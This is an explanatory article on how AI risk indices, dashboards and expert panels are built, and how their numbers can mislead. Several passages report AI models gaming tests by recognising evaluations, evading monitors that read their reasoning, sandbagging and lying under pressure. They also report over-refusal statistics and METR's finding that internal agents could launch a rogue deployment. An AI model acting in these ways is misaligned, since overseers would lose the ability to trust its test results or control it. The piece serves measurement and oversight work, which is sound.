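# Risk indices and dashboards for advanced AI: building them, updating them and using them in decisions

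## What an AI risk index is and what its number can mean

A risk index for advanced AI condenses many signs of danger, such as test results, expert ratings, forecasts and news, into one number, grade or clock reading. Rating agencies have long graded bonds in a similar way, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has kept a Doomsday Clock since 1947 to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Most of the AI versions date from 2024 or later, and their makers include a business school, a forecasting website, companies that test AI models and several nonprofits. The indices are usually meant for people, such as ministers or company boards, who have to make decisions about AI without reading hundreds of pages of test results.

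These indices measure at least five different things, although their names and numbers look similar. Not all of them measure how dangerous AI is at the moment, and a reader who mixes them up can conclude that danger is rising when it is falling.

### The basic terms

An *indicator* is one observed quantity that someone takes as a sign of danger or safety. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes its tests of models on a website called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the site's many indicators measures how well a model's safeguards hold when attackers use jailbreaks (prompts written to get round the safeguards) to seek help with chemical weapons. For Gemini 4 Neon, a Google DeepMind model from November 2026, the measured chance that the safeguards break within one attempt is 5.7%.

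The tracker as a whole is a *dashboard*, a display of indicators that its keepers update over time. It covers 17 benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and 78 model reports, and shows results separately for each test. A *composite index* combines several indicators or judgements into one number or grade. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced one, the Risk Index, in late 2025. It gives each model its average score on six tests, from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. A *reading* is an index's value on a given date. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a reading of 33.6 at the index's launch, the lowest among the leading models.

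*Hazard* means the capacity to cause harm. *Risk* means the probability of a stated harm within a stated period, together with the size of that harm. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent is a hazard even on a disconnected computer in a locked room. Its risk depends on who can use it, how many of those people want to kill, whether they can buy the chemicals and whether the safeguards hold. So the 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon does not mean a 5.7% chance of a chemical attack.

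An *ordinal scale* ranks values but doesn't define the distance between them. In school grades, for example, a B is better than a C and a C is better than a D, but the two steps need not be equal.

Finally, a *threshold* is a value that, once reached, calls for an action named in advance. For example, a company might have a rule that it withdraws a model if more than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeed. People also use the word much more loosely. IMD (2026), the Swiss business school behind the AI Safety Clock, pointed to "certain thresholds" that would move its clock next, among them AI agents that run continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight. That threshold has no value attached, and crossing it leads to no set action except perhaps another move of the clock. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, applies the stricter sense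 in one of its indicators, which is whether a company has measurable thresholds that "trigger specific responses". It found that even the fuller safety frameworks of the leading companies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds.

### Five things a published number may stand for

Some indices measure what models can do. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale so that readers can compare models over time. It does not measure harm, so a model that improves at mathematics and one that improves at breaking into computers might climb by the same amount.

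Other indices measure how models behave in tests. The index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether models keep refusing under common adversarial techniques. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index also belongs mostly in this group, since it includes tests of whether a model lies under pressure or does harm in text-based games, though the newsletter at one point calls it a "risk capabilities index". A model's rank on behaviour can differ widely from its rank on capability. When the center's dashboard launched, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the separate rankings for text and vision capability but came ninth on the Risk Index, while Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged second on capability, had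 the best Risk Index score.

The Chinese organisation Concordia AI deliberately combines capability and safety in its Risk Index, which draws on a score for each model's capability and another for its safety in four domains: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The index is closer to what most people mean by danger than either score alone. But a high value could come from a strong model with ordinary safeguards or a weaker model with terrible ones, and these cases would need different remedies.

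An index can also measure how well companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute has seven outside experts grade nine companies on practices such as external testing, whistleblower protection and publishing safety policies. In July 2026 Anthropic came top with a C+ and Mistral came last with an F. The grades are a poor guide to how hazardous a company's models are. DeepSeek got an F although it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies, while Anthropic had built Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. The grades also depend on what companies disclose, and the institute concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

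An index can also track how prepared society is. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work) arrives in 2030, and combines forecasts about what the world will look like by then, including one about a public list of AI safety incidents. Hickman (2025) explains in *Announcing Indexes* that a rise means forecasters have become more optimistic about 2030. The index therefore measures expectations, and it can move when only forecasters' minds have changed. Hickman says the method is attractive because someone building an index need not strictly define the big question it addresses. That makes it possible to say something about "readiness" at all, but it also means nobody can check later whether the reading was right.

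The last kind of number is the probability of a stated harm. Globaïa's *Faster Than Oversight*, a dashboard that does not combine its indicators, reports a 10% probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, and a 5% probability that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, from the 2026 round of the expert panel LEAP. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, cites the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who put the probability that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

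The two figures of about 10% refer to different outcomes, and only Hubinger's conflicts with the panel's 5%. Permanent disempowerment may leave everyone alive, so one person could consistently hold both the survey's 10% and the panel's 5%. But if AI kills everyone within ten years, it has also killed more than 10% of humanity by 2100, so anyone who accepts Hubinger's odds must put the panel's event above 10%, at least twice the panel's estimate. Readers can check estimates against each other this way when they specify a harm and a date, which a clock reading or a grade doesn't do. Such estimates can still be poor. Globaïa warns that "p(doom)", the informal name for the probability of an AI catastrophe, varies heavily with whom a survey asks and what it asks them.

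### How capability can rise while risk falls

In a hypothetical case, the harm is an AI-assisted biological attack that kills at least a thousand people within a year. Twenty groups would like to carry one out, and each acts independently.

In the first year, the best available model scores 40 on a test of laboratory skill. Each of the twenty groups has a 50% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, and a group that gets past them has a 1% chance of carrying out the attack. Each group's chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, and the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

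The next year's model scores 60. It gives more useful help, so a group that gets that help now succeeds 2% of the time. But the developer has rebuilt the safeguards, and only 5% of groups get past them. Each group's chance drops to 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the overall probability drops to about 2%. The capability score rose by half, while the probability of the harm fell by almost four fifths.

Now suppose that someone steals the second model and posts it online, where anyone can strip out the safeguards. Every group now gets the help, each has a 2% chance of succeeding, and the probability that at least one succeeds rises to about 33%. Risk has gone up sixteenfold while the capability score has stayed at 60, and that score had risen in the year when risk fell.

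Risk falls as capability rises in this example only because the example assumes that capability doubles the attackers' success rate while the safeguards improve tenfold. With other numbers, capability and risk rise together. No one can tell from a capability measurement alone which of these situations they are in.

### The main indices compared

The five indices below recur most often in what follows.

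| Index | What it scores | Who sets the value | Scale | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMD's *AI Safety Clock* | AI's sophistication, autonomy and ability to act in the world, against regulation | IMD researchers, using a news-tracking dashboard and expert opinion | Minutes to midnight; fewer is worse | Irregularly |
| Center for AI Safety Risk Index | Each model's behaviour on six tests | The centre, by averaging test scores | 0 to 100; lower is safer | As the centre tests new models |
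| Concordia AI Risk Index | Each model's capability and safety in four domains | Concordia AI, from test scores | Index points; higher is worse | With monitoring reports, the first for the third quarter of 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute AI Safety Index | Risk management at nine companies | Seven outside reviewers | F to A+ (0 to 4.3); higher is better | Twice a year |
| Metaculus AGI 2030 Readiness Index | Expected preparedness for AGI in 2030 | Forecasters on eight questions; the index's author picks the weights | −100 to 100; higher is better | As forecasts change |

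A rise in Metaculus's index is good news, but a rise in Concordia AI's is bad news, because the scales run in opposite directions. Indices can also share a name but measure different things. Artificial Analysis's "safety index" is about models' refusals, while the Future of Life Institute's is about companies' conduct.

IMD's clock has stood at 18 minutes to midnight since March 2026, and it is the hardest of the five to classify. Its three technical dimensions concern what AI can do, but it also tracks regulation, which is closer to preparedness. IMD calls the clock's position symbolic and says it does not try to predict uncontrolled AGI, though the reading looks like a forecast because midnight stands for the point at which uncontrolled AGI could do significant harm.

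### Why 50 is not a quarter more than 40

If an ordinal index rises from 40 to 50, readers cannot tell from it whether the danger has grown by 25%. An ordinal scale fixes only the order of its values, so any relabelling that keeps that order is an equally good version of the scale.

The percentage change in an index depends on how its designer chose to number the scale. Suppose the index rises from 40 to 50, an increase of 25%. Replacing every value x with x²/100 keeps the scale between 0 and 100 and ranks everything as before, but the same change is now from 16 to 25, an increase of 56%. Using 10√x instead makes it a change from about 63 to 71, an increase of 12%. The evidence is the same in all three versions.

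Percentage changes are meaningful only on a scale whose zero means none of what is being measured, even if the steps on the scale are equal. Degrees Celsius are equal steps, but a day at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as a day at 10, because the zero is a convention. Concordia AI reported that the highest loss-of-control value reached by any model rose 50% in a year. Suppose, for illustration, that it rose from 20 to 30. If the designers had added 20 points to every score, the same change would be from 40 to 50, a rise of 25%.

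Ratios on the other indices call for the same caution. IMD (2025) moved its clock four minutes in September 2025, and the next move, in March 2026, was two minutes. A minute doesn't represent a fixed amount of danger, so the first move can't be read as twice as large a change in risk. Anthropic's 2.66 from the Future of Life Institute is about double Meta's 1.32, but reviewers gave letter grades, which the institute converted to numbers using the American grade-point convention (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F). A different convention would give a different ratio. Percentage comparisons are meaningless on the Metaculus scale because it passes through zero.

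Unlike an ordinal index, a probability shows how much a risk has changed. If the chance of a stated harm rises from 40% to 50%, that harm is a quarter more likely. Someone weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents needs a probability, since an ordinal reading can at most support the conclusion that the risk is worse than last year.

### Four questions to ask of any reading

Which harm does the number refer to? By when? For whom? And what would make it fall (or, where higher is better, rise)?

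The LEAP panel's 5% does well on three of these: the event is AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, the deadline is 2100, and the victims could be anyone. But a decision-maker who wants to know what would lower the figure also needs the chain of causes behind it, as in the invented case, where one can see that better safeguards lowered the figure.

The IMD clock is less precise. It tracks the risk of "significant harm" from uncontrolled AGI to humanity in general, and its minutes don't correspond to any length of calendar time. IMD says effective regulation would turn the clock back, but the clock combines a proprietary dashboard with expert opinion, so an outsider can't work out how much regulation would move it back a minute.

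Who is at risk matters most when an index averages over different victims. The Future of Life Institute's grades cover users' privacy, military use and preparations against human extinction, among other things. Anthropic's overall C+ includes a B- for current harms and a D+ for existential safety, where no company scored higher. Someone worried about extinction should use the D+ and mostly ignore the C+.

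Asking what would improve a company's grade also shows how the company could raise it with little effort. The institute advises DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai to publish a full safety framework. Publishing one would probably raise their grades immediately, but it could reduce the actual danger only if the companies followed it.

Some numbers cannot fall, however much later models improve. Concordia AI's 50% refers to one of these, a cumulative maximum, which is the highest value any model has reached so far. This is arguably the right thing to track for models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) are public, since nobody can recall them. But if a developer repairs or withdraws a model, the maximum can still reflect a danger that may be gone.

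## Choosing the observable indicators

Nobody can measure the danger from AI directly, so the builder of an index has to choose indicators that people can observe and argue that they are related to harm. The strength of that argument depends on how many steps separate the indicator from the harm, who can see the indicator and how late, and how easily a company could improve it without making anyone safer. These requirements often conflict. For example, a count of deaths is as close to the harm as an indicator can get, but it is available only after people have died, while a test score can be available within days of a model's release but may have little to do with deaths.

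### From the sign to the harm

Biological weapons are a useful example because testers have measured AI models on several of the steps needed to make them. The first step is knowledge. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models overtook PhD-level biologists on open-ended questions in early 2024.

An attacker also needs a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions), the genetic material and the skill to do the work. AISI studied some of these later steps too, and found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. The AI group's success rate implied by this ratio depends on the internet-only group's rate. If 10% of the internet-only group succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have;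 if 50% did, about 82% would have.

Models did worse at designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to finish a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. So in 2025 an index of biology questions would have shown models above expert level, while an index of complete plasmid designs would have shown them failing. (Newer models may well have closed that gap, since AISI's results cover models released up to October 2025.)

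A builder therefore needs to write down the whole path and mark which step each indicator observes. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends a similar approach that starts from broad catastrophic contexts and narrows them to specific outcomes where a model might be useful to an attacker. AIGI (2025), the AI governance initiative at Oxford, wants the path quantified wherever possible. After an expert meeting on risk tiers, it argued that such modelling helps the public understand what risk a system poses, instead of only whether a harmful capability exists.

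Developers often take a shortcut and compare a new model with an old one. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that testers have already evaluated. This takes little effort, and it is reasonable if the old model really was safe and the world hasn't changed much since.

Comparing a model with competitors' models is harder to defend. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the safety policies of twelve companies, found that several measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively over time. As a hypothetical example, if each new release may be up to 5% riskier than the riskiest model already on the market, ten releases in a row can raise the risk by 63% without any company breaking its rule.

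### Who can see it, and who can game it

Companies hold much of the information an index builder would most like to have, including how often users try to misuse a model, how often they succeed, and what the company's own agents do when nobody is watching. Companies have lately been disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades what AI companies disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The major gaps include the effects of models after release. Outsiders can still run tests on public models, which partly explains why the two indices below consist of test scores.

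Developers can also game tests, sometimes without meaning to. If an index counts only how often a model refuses harmful requests, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Scale Labs' *FORTRESS*, a test of safeguards in national security and public safety, therefore has two scores out of 100, one for potential risk and one for refusing harmless requests. Among the models of early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a low risk score of 14.09 but the highest over-refusal score, 21.8. DeepSeek-R1 was the reverse, with 78.05 for risk and 0.06 for over-refusal. OpenAI's o1 had most of Claude's safety advantage over DeepSeek-R1, with a risk score of 21.69, but its over-refusal score was 5.2, about a quarter of Claude's.

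Over-refusal belongs next to an index of danger, as a check on how a developer got its score. It isn't itself a catastrophic risk, so it would be odd to add it to the index.

### Six tests in one average

The Center for AI Safety runs the tests for its Risk Index itself, so every model takes the same tests. This avoids a common problem with companies' self-reported scores, which often come from different tests or set-ups. The table lists the six tests, with invented scores for two models and each model's index score, which is the plain average.

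| Test | What it records | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | How useful the model is on biology questions that matter for both medicine and weapons | 5 | 80 |
| Agent Red Teaming | How well the model withstands jailbreaks | 15 | 65 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | The gap between stated confidence and accuracy on very hard academic questions | 80 | 10 |
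| MASK | How easily pressure makes the model give answers it knows to be false | 40 | 20 |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios | 40 | 20 |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text adventure games | 30 | 15 |
| **Average** | | **35** | **35** |

Model A is a boastful model that won't help with viruses. Model B is modest, fairly honest and quite willing to help with viruses. They tie at 35, although anyone worried about a biological attack should much prefer A. (A different kind of average could separate them, but it would need a reason to count one test for more than another.)

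The overconfidence test is the strangest indicator in the group because its result improves automatically as models get more capable. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence for every answer and gets 30% of them right, a gap of 60 points. Its successor still gives 90% confidence every time but gets 80% right. The gap shrinks to 10 points and the Risk Index falls by more than eight points, only because the new model is more accurate. Higher accuracy on biology or computing questions is, if anything, a reason for more concern. The test is therefore a poor choice for an index that people will use to judge whether safety is keeping up with capability.

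The virology test has a milder version of the same problem. A low score could mean that the model refused or that it didn't know the answer. Neither helps an attacker at the time, so it's reasonable to count both as safe. Refusal is the weaker protection, though, because a jailbreak can extract knowledge the model has but can't add what it lacks.

A single measure of danger could reasonably combine scores as different as overconfidence on exam questions and harm in text games, because all six scores might partly reflect one trait, roughly how much successful effort a developer has put into making the model behave. If so, each test is a noisy measurement of that trait, and an average of the six is more reliable than any one of them. Researchers could check this by testing whether the six scores rise and fall together across models of similar capability.

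But even if they do, the average would measure good behaviour, and some of the behaviours it covers are much more closely linked to particular harms than others. Help with virology is a few steps away from a mass-casualty attack. Overconfidence can lead fairly directly to bad medical or legal advice, but the route from there to catastrophe is long and unclear. A model that robs a shopkeeper in a text adventure may be following the conventions of the game. The index seems defensible as a ranking of models by conduct, but it would be more useful as a measure of danger if the virology and jailbreak scores were shown separately from the rest.

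Claude Opus 4.5's leading score of 33.6 dates from the index's launch and says nothing about the models that have come out since.

### Capability and safety as separate scores

Concordia AI scores capability and safety separately, which the virology test does not. Concordia AI's first report gave models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, both scores in each of its four domains. It announced its headline results without the exact formula that combines the two scores into a Risk Index, and the choice of formula can change which model looks more dangerous.

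The four models and two formulas below are invented. The first formula multiplies capability by the shortfall in safety (100 minus the safety score) and divides by 100. The second averages capability and the shortfall.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Multiplied | Averaged | On the Risk Pareto Frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 90 | 8 | 45 | Yes |
| Q | 70 | 50 | 35 | 60 | Yes |
| R | 60 | 60 | 24 | 50 | No |
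| S | 20 | 10 | 18 | 55 | Yes |

Model S has limited capabilities and almost no safeguards. Its risk score is lower than Model R's if the formula multiplies capability by lack of safeguards, but higher if it averages them. Multiplication fits misuse better, because a lack of safeguards adds no risk when a model isn't capable of causing harm.

The last column shows which models are on Concordia AI's "Risk Pareto Frontier", the set of models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. R is off the frontier because Q is more capable and less safe. This method needs no formula, so it avoids any argument about weights, but being on the frontier isn't necessarily a bad sign. The most capable model is always on it, however good its safeguards, so P is on it despite being the safest of the four.

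Concordia AI found that most models on the frontier are reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Reasoning models score far higher on capability than other models, so many of them would be on the frontier for capability alone. It is more worrying that their safety scores were roughly the same as those of other models, which means the extra capability had come without extra safeguards.

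In the first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the highest Risk Index of any model had risen over one year in all four domains, by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biological risks, 17% in chemical risks and 50% in loss of control. A single model can raise this maximum even while several developers' models become safer. The indices for the GPT and Claude families stayed low in every domain. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in the three misuse domains, while xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss of control and Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risks.

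The results also depended heavily on which test Concordia AI used for a given safeguard. Two of its benchmarks measure how often models refuse harmful biology questions. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than four fifths of the harmful prompts, but on SOSBench-Bio only 15% did.

Concordia AI uses MASK, the honesty test that is also in the Center for AI Safety's index, as an indicator for loss of control. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 (higher is more honest here), and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI reasons that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions, so dishonesty could be an early warning. That is plausible, but there are many more steps between lying in a test and escaping human control than between getting virology advice and making a virus, and nobody has observed most of the steps towards escape.

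Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, carried two later updates. In May 2026, with its first-quarter report, Concordia AI announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety in loss of control had stagnated, a split that one overall number could have hidden. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17% to 50% in the first report, and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The August update came just after Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform on July 19, so anyone comparing the figures first needs to find out how much of the jump came from the models and how much from any change in the tests or scoring.

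### Tests that run out of room

Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* scores the reliability of benchmarks from 0 to 1, using a list of 57 failure modes and 196 ways to mitigate them. Someone building a risk index could check candidate benchmarks against this list. A few of the failures matter especially for risk indices because they make danger look smaller or steadier than it is.

A test with a maximum score can't measure improvement beyond it. In the year before Concordia AI's first report, the top score on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7. It can rise by at most another 8.3 points, less than a quarter of that year's gain, however much the underlying ability improves. The top score on WMDP-Cyber, a test of knowledge about cyberattacks, rose from 68.9 to 88.0, so it has little room left either. CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, still had plenty of room, with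 a top score of 40. An index that averages the three would probably show slower progress the following year even if models were improving faster than before.

Flat scores are also hard to interpret. Concordia AI found that scores on WMDP-Chem, which tests knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, had risen only slightly and varied little between models. The models' chemical knowledge might have been improving slowly, or the test might have stopped distinguishing good models from very good ones. Either could explain why the chemical index rose only 17%.

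Models can outscore human experts. PhD-level biologists scored 38% on AISI's biology questions, and the best models scored about 60% higher in relative terms, or roughly 61%. An index that stopped at "expert level" would have missed the progress beyond 38%, and the test could still measure about 39 points of further improvement.

Some measures have no maximum score. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models complete half the time. That length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least every eight months or so. To keep using this measure, testers have to write longer tasks and estimate the human time for each one. The other obvious option, when models reach the top of a test, is to replace it with a harder one, but this breaks the data series.

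### Models that recognise the test

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which undermines indicators of behaviour more than other indicators. Suppose a model does something harmful in 20% of the situations where it believes the stakes are real, and never when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises half of all tests, testers will see harm in 10% of them. If the next version recognises 90%, testers will see harm in only 2%, even though it behaves just as badly in real use.

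Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score in the Center for AI Safety's first Risk Index ranking, but Anthropic's own audit of the model, mentioned in the same newsletter, noted a tendency toward evaluation awareness and dishonesty. Three of the index's six tests (MASK, Machiavelli and TextQuests Harm) measure conduct that a model could improve if it suspected a test, and a text adventure game differs enough from ordinary office work that it could raise that suspicion. The model may well have deserved first place, but nobody can tell from its score of 33.6 how much of its lead would remain outside the tests.

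The problem had grown by November 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (the safety document released with the model) reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, according to passages quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Testers often detect awareness by reading that reasoning, so if models get better at keeping things out of it, the measured rate of awareness will be too low.

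Capability tests have a related weakness called *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. AISI found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but it found no evidence of models trying it unprompted in its tests up to late 2025. Capability scores therefore seem more trustworthy than behaviour scores for now. Index maintainers can at least publish, next to each behaviour score, how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and treat an improvement with suspicion when that rate has also risen.

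### How hard the testers try

A test score also depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's best or worst behavior. Much of this effort goes into *scaffolds*, software around a model that lets it use tools and split a task into parts. In late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, by almost 40% over the strongest model with a basic scaffold. AISI found that the newest models in a basic scaffold had historically failed to match the previous generation's best agent, though the gap had narrowed in its latest results. An index could therefore record a fall in capability because testers spent less time setting up the new model. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

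Effort matters at least as much for safeguards. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, so an indicator that recorded only whether experts could break the safeguards would have been the same for all of them. It would not have shown the large improvement between two models released six months apart, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.

A success rate for a fixed number of attempts reflects such differences, but readers need to know the number of attempts. Gray Swan's 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons is the success rate for a single attempt. If fifty attempts each had that chance independently, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. The true figure is likely lower because real attempts aren't independent, and a model that resists one prompt will probably resist similar ones. Determined attackers will try more than once, so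 anyone publishing an indicator of their chances should state how many attempts, how much expert time and which tools were assumed.

### Models that outsiders never test

Public indices mostly cover models that the public can use. That's roughly right for tracking misuse by outsiders, who would have to steal an unreleased model to misuse it, but wrong for tracking loss of control, because a company's own agents could cause serious trouble before any release. In its October 2026 statement *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, AISI said that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development.

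METR's *Progress Report* (2026) provides the best evidence on this so far. It summarises the first Frontier Risk Report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used those models. It concluded that AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without humans knowing. No outsider could have learned this from public models' test scores, and METR could do the work only because the companies agreed to give it access.

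The gap affects cyber risk as well. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities (Last Week in AI, 2026). This threshold is one of the most serious in the framework. Outsiders could not yet test Astra, so an index limited to released models would have shown no change on the day of the announcement.

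A builder can roughly estimate how much capability an indicator misses when it covers only public models. If a company's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, and the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, the internal model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long. With an eight-month lead, it can handle tasks twice as long. The lead is a guess unless companies disclose it, and the correction covers only capability, not whether the internal model has safeguards or whether the company monitors what it does.

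## Collecting expert judgement

Some inputs to a risk index can't be measured by testing, so builders ask experts. No benchmark gives the probability that AI causes a million deaths by 2030, or shows whether a company's whistleblowing policy would work if someone made a real complaint. The resulting estimates can differ more than a hundredfold depending on who is on the panel, which harm they are asked about and how the builder combines their answers, so anyone publishing an expert estimate should publish all three with it.

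### From a panel to a number

The builder first chooses a panel and writes down who qualifies. The builder then defines the harm, including its size and a deadline, precisely enough that two panellists would later agree on whether it had happened. Each panellist privately gives a probability and the reasons for it. The builder shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and lets them revise. After one or more rounds, the builder pools the final answers into one figure.

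*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the Delphi method as structured expert consensus through iterative, anonymous feedback. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous professor, and revision lets people who misread the question correct themselves. Neither helps if the panel was unbalanced from the start. The same review lists selection bias among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with framing effects and anchoring (the pull of a number the respondent has already seen). Showing panellists each other's answers arguably adds another anchor.

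A builder also has to report the question that the panel answered. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, asked its experts what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions as the closest match to AI in 2030. It first reported the answers as probabilities. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute changed the wording after critics objected. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" description, which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert who is certain that AI will end up halfway between two descriptions might still answer 50% for each, because they expect the panel to split evenly.

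### Mean or median

Suppose five experts put the probability of some catastrophe at 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 60%. The median, the middle answer, is 3%. The mean is 14%, which is far from what any of the five believes. If the fifth expert raises their estimate to 90%, the mean rises to 20% and the median stays at 3%.

The median therefore protects an index against one eccentric panellist, but it ignores how worried that panellist is. If the fifth expert is the only one who has worked with a company's unreleased models, the 60% may be the most informative answer of the five. A decision-maker who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because giving each answer a one-in-five chance of being right produces an overall probability of 14%. One compromise is to convert each probability to odds and take their geometric mean (the fifth root of their product), which gives a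 probability of about 5% here.

There is good evidence for pooling forecasts in some form. In 2022, 169 forecasters answered questions about threats to humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This result doesn't show whether the median beats the mean. The 38 questions also concerned things like AI benchmarks and the price of hydrogen, and a method that works for those may not work for rare disasters.

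A builder can publish both the mean and the median. When the mean is several times the median, a minority of the panel is much more worried than the rest, and readers should know that.

### The Delphi study of June 2026

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Panellists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings and each other's anonymised comments, some with an AI-generated summary.

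Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The study's headline figures are the mean number of points that experts placed on the catastrophic level.

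Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks received at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The table gives the five with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
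| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The intervals show how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They may not contain the true risk, because a panel whose members all overestimate the danger could produce a narrow interval around a wrong number. The first two intervals overlap almost completely, so the study gives little basis for ranking dangerous capabilities above weapons and cyberattacks. The two categories also overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could count under either.

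The fall from 21.5% to 12% is also a weak guide to what policy could achieve. The study deliberately left the mitigations vague because details such as a spending figure might have anchored the answers, so experts who gave the same estimate may have had quite different policies in mind.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defined the catastrophic level across ten kinds of harm. It would include any of the following: over a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, several countries losing power, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Putting a million deaths on the same level as $100 billion implies a price of $100,000 per life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

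The financial anchor may be much easier to reach than the others. One panellist wrote that even with pragmatic mitigations, the cost of discriminatory AI would be hard to keep under $20 billion a year. Over five years that is $100 billion, so an expert who added up the annual costs could have called the harm a catastrophe even if nobody died.

Readers can easily lose sight of these anchors. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire the ability to make dangerous weapons, or do harm that "could kill millions". But the experts' estimate also includes catastrophic losses of money, privacy or democracy, and the published figure does not show how much of the probability involves deaths.

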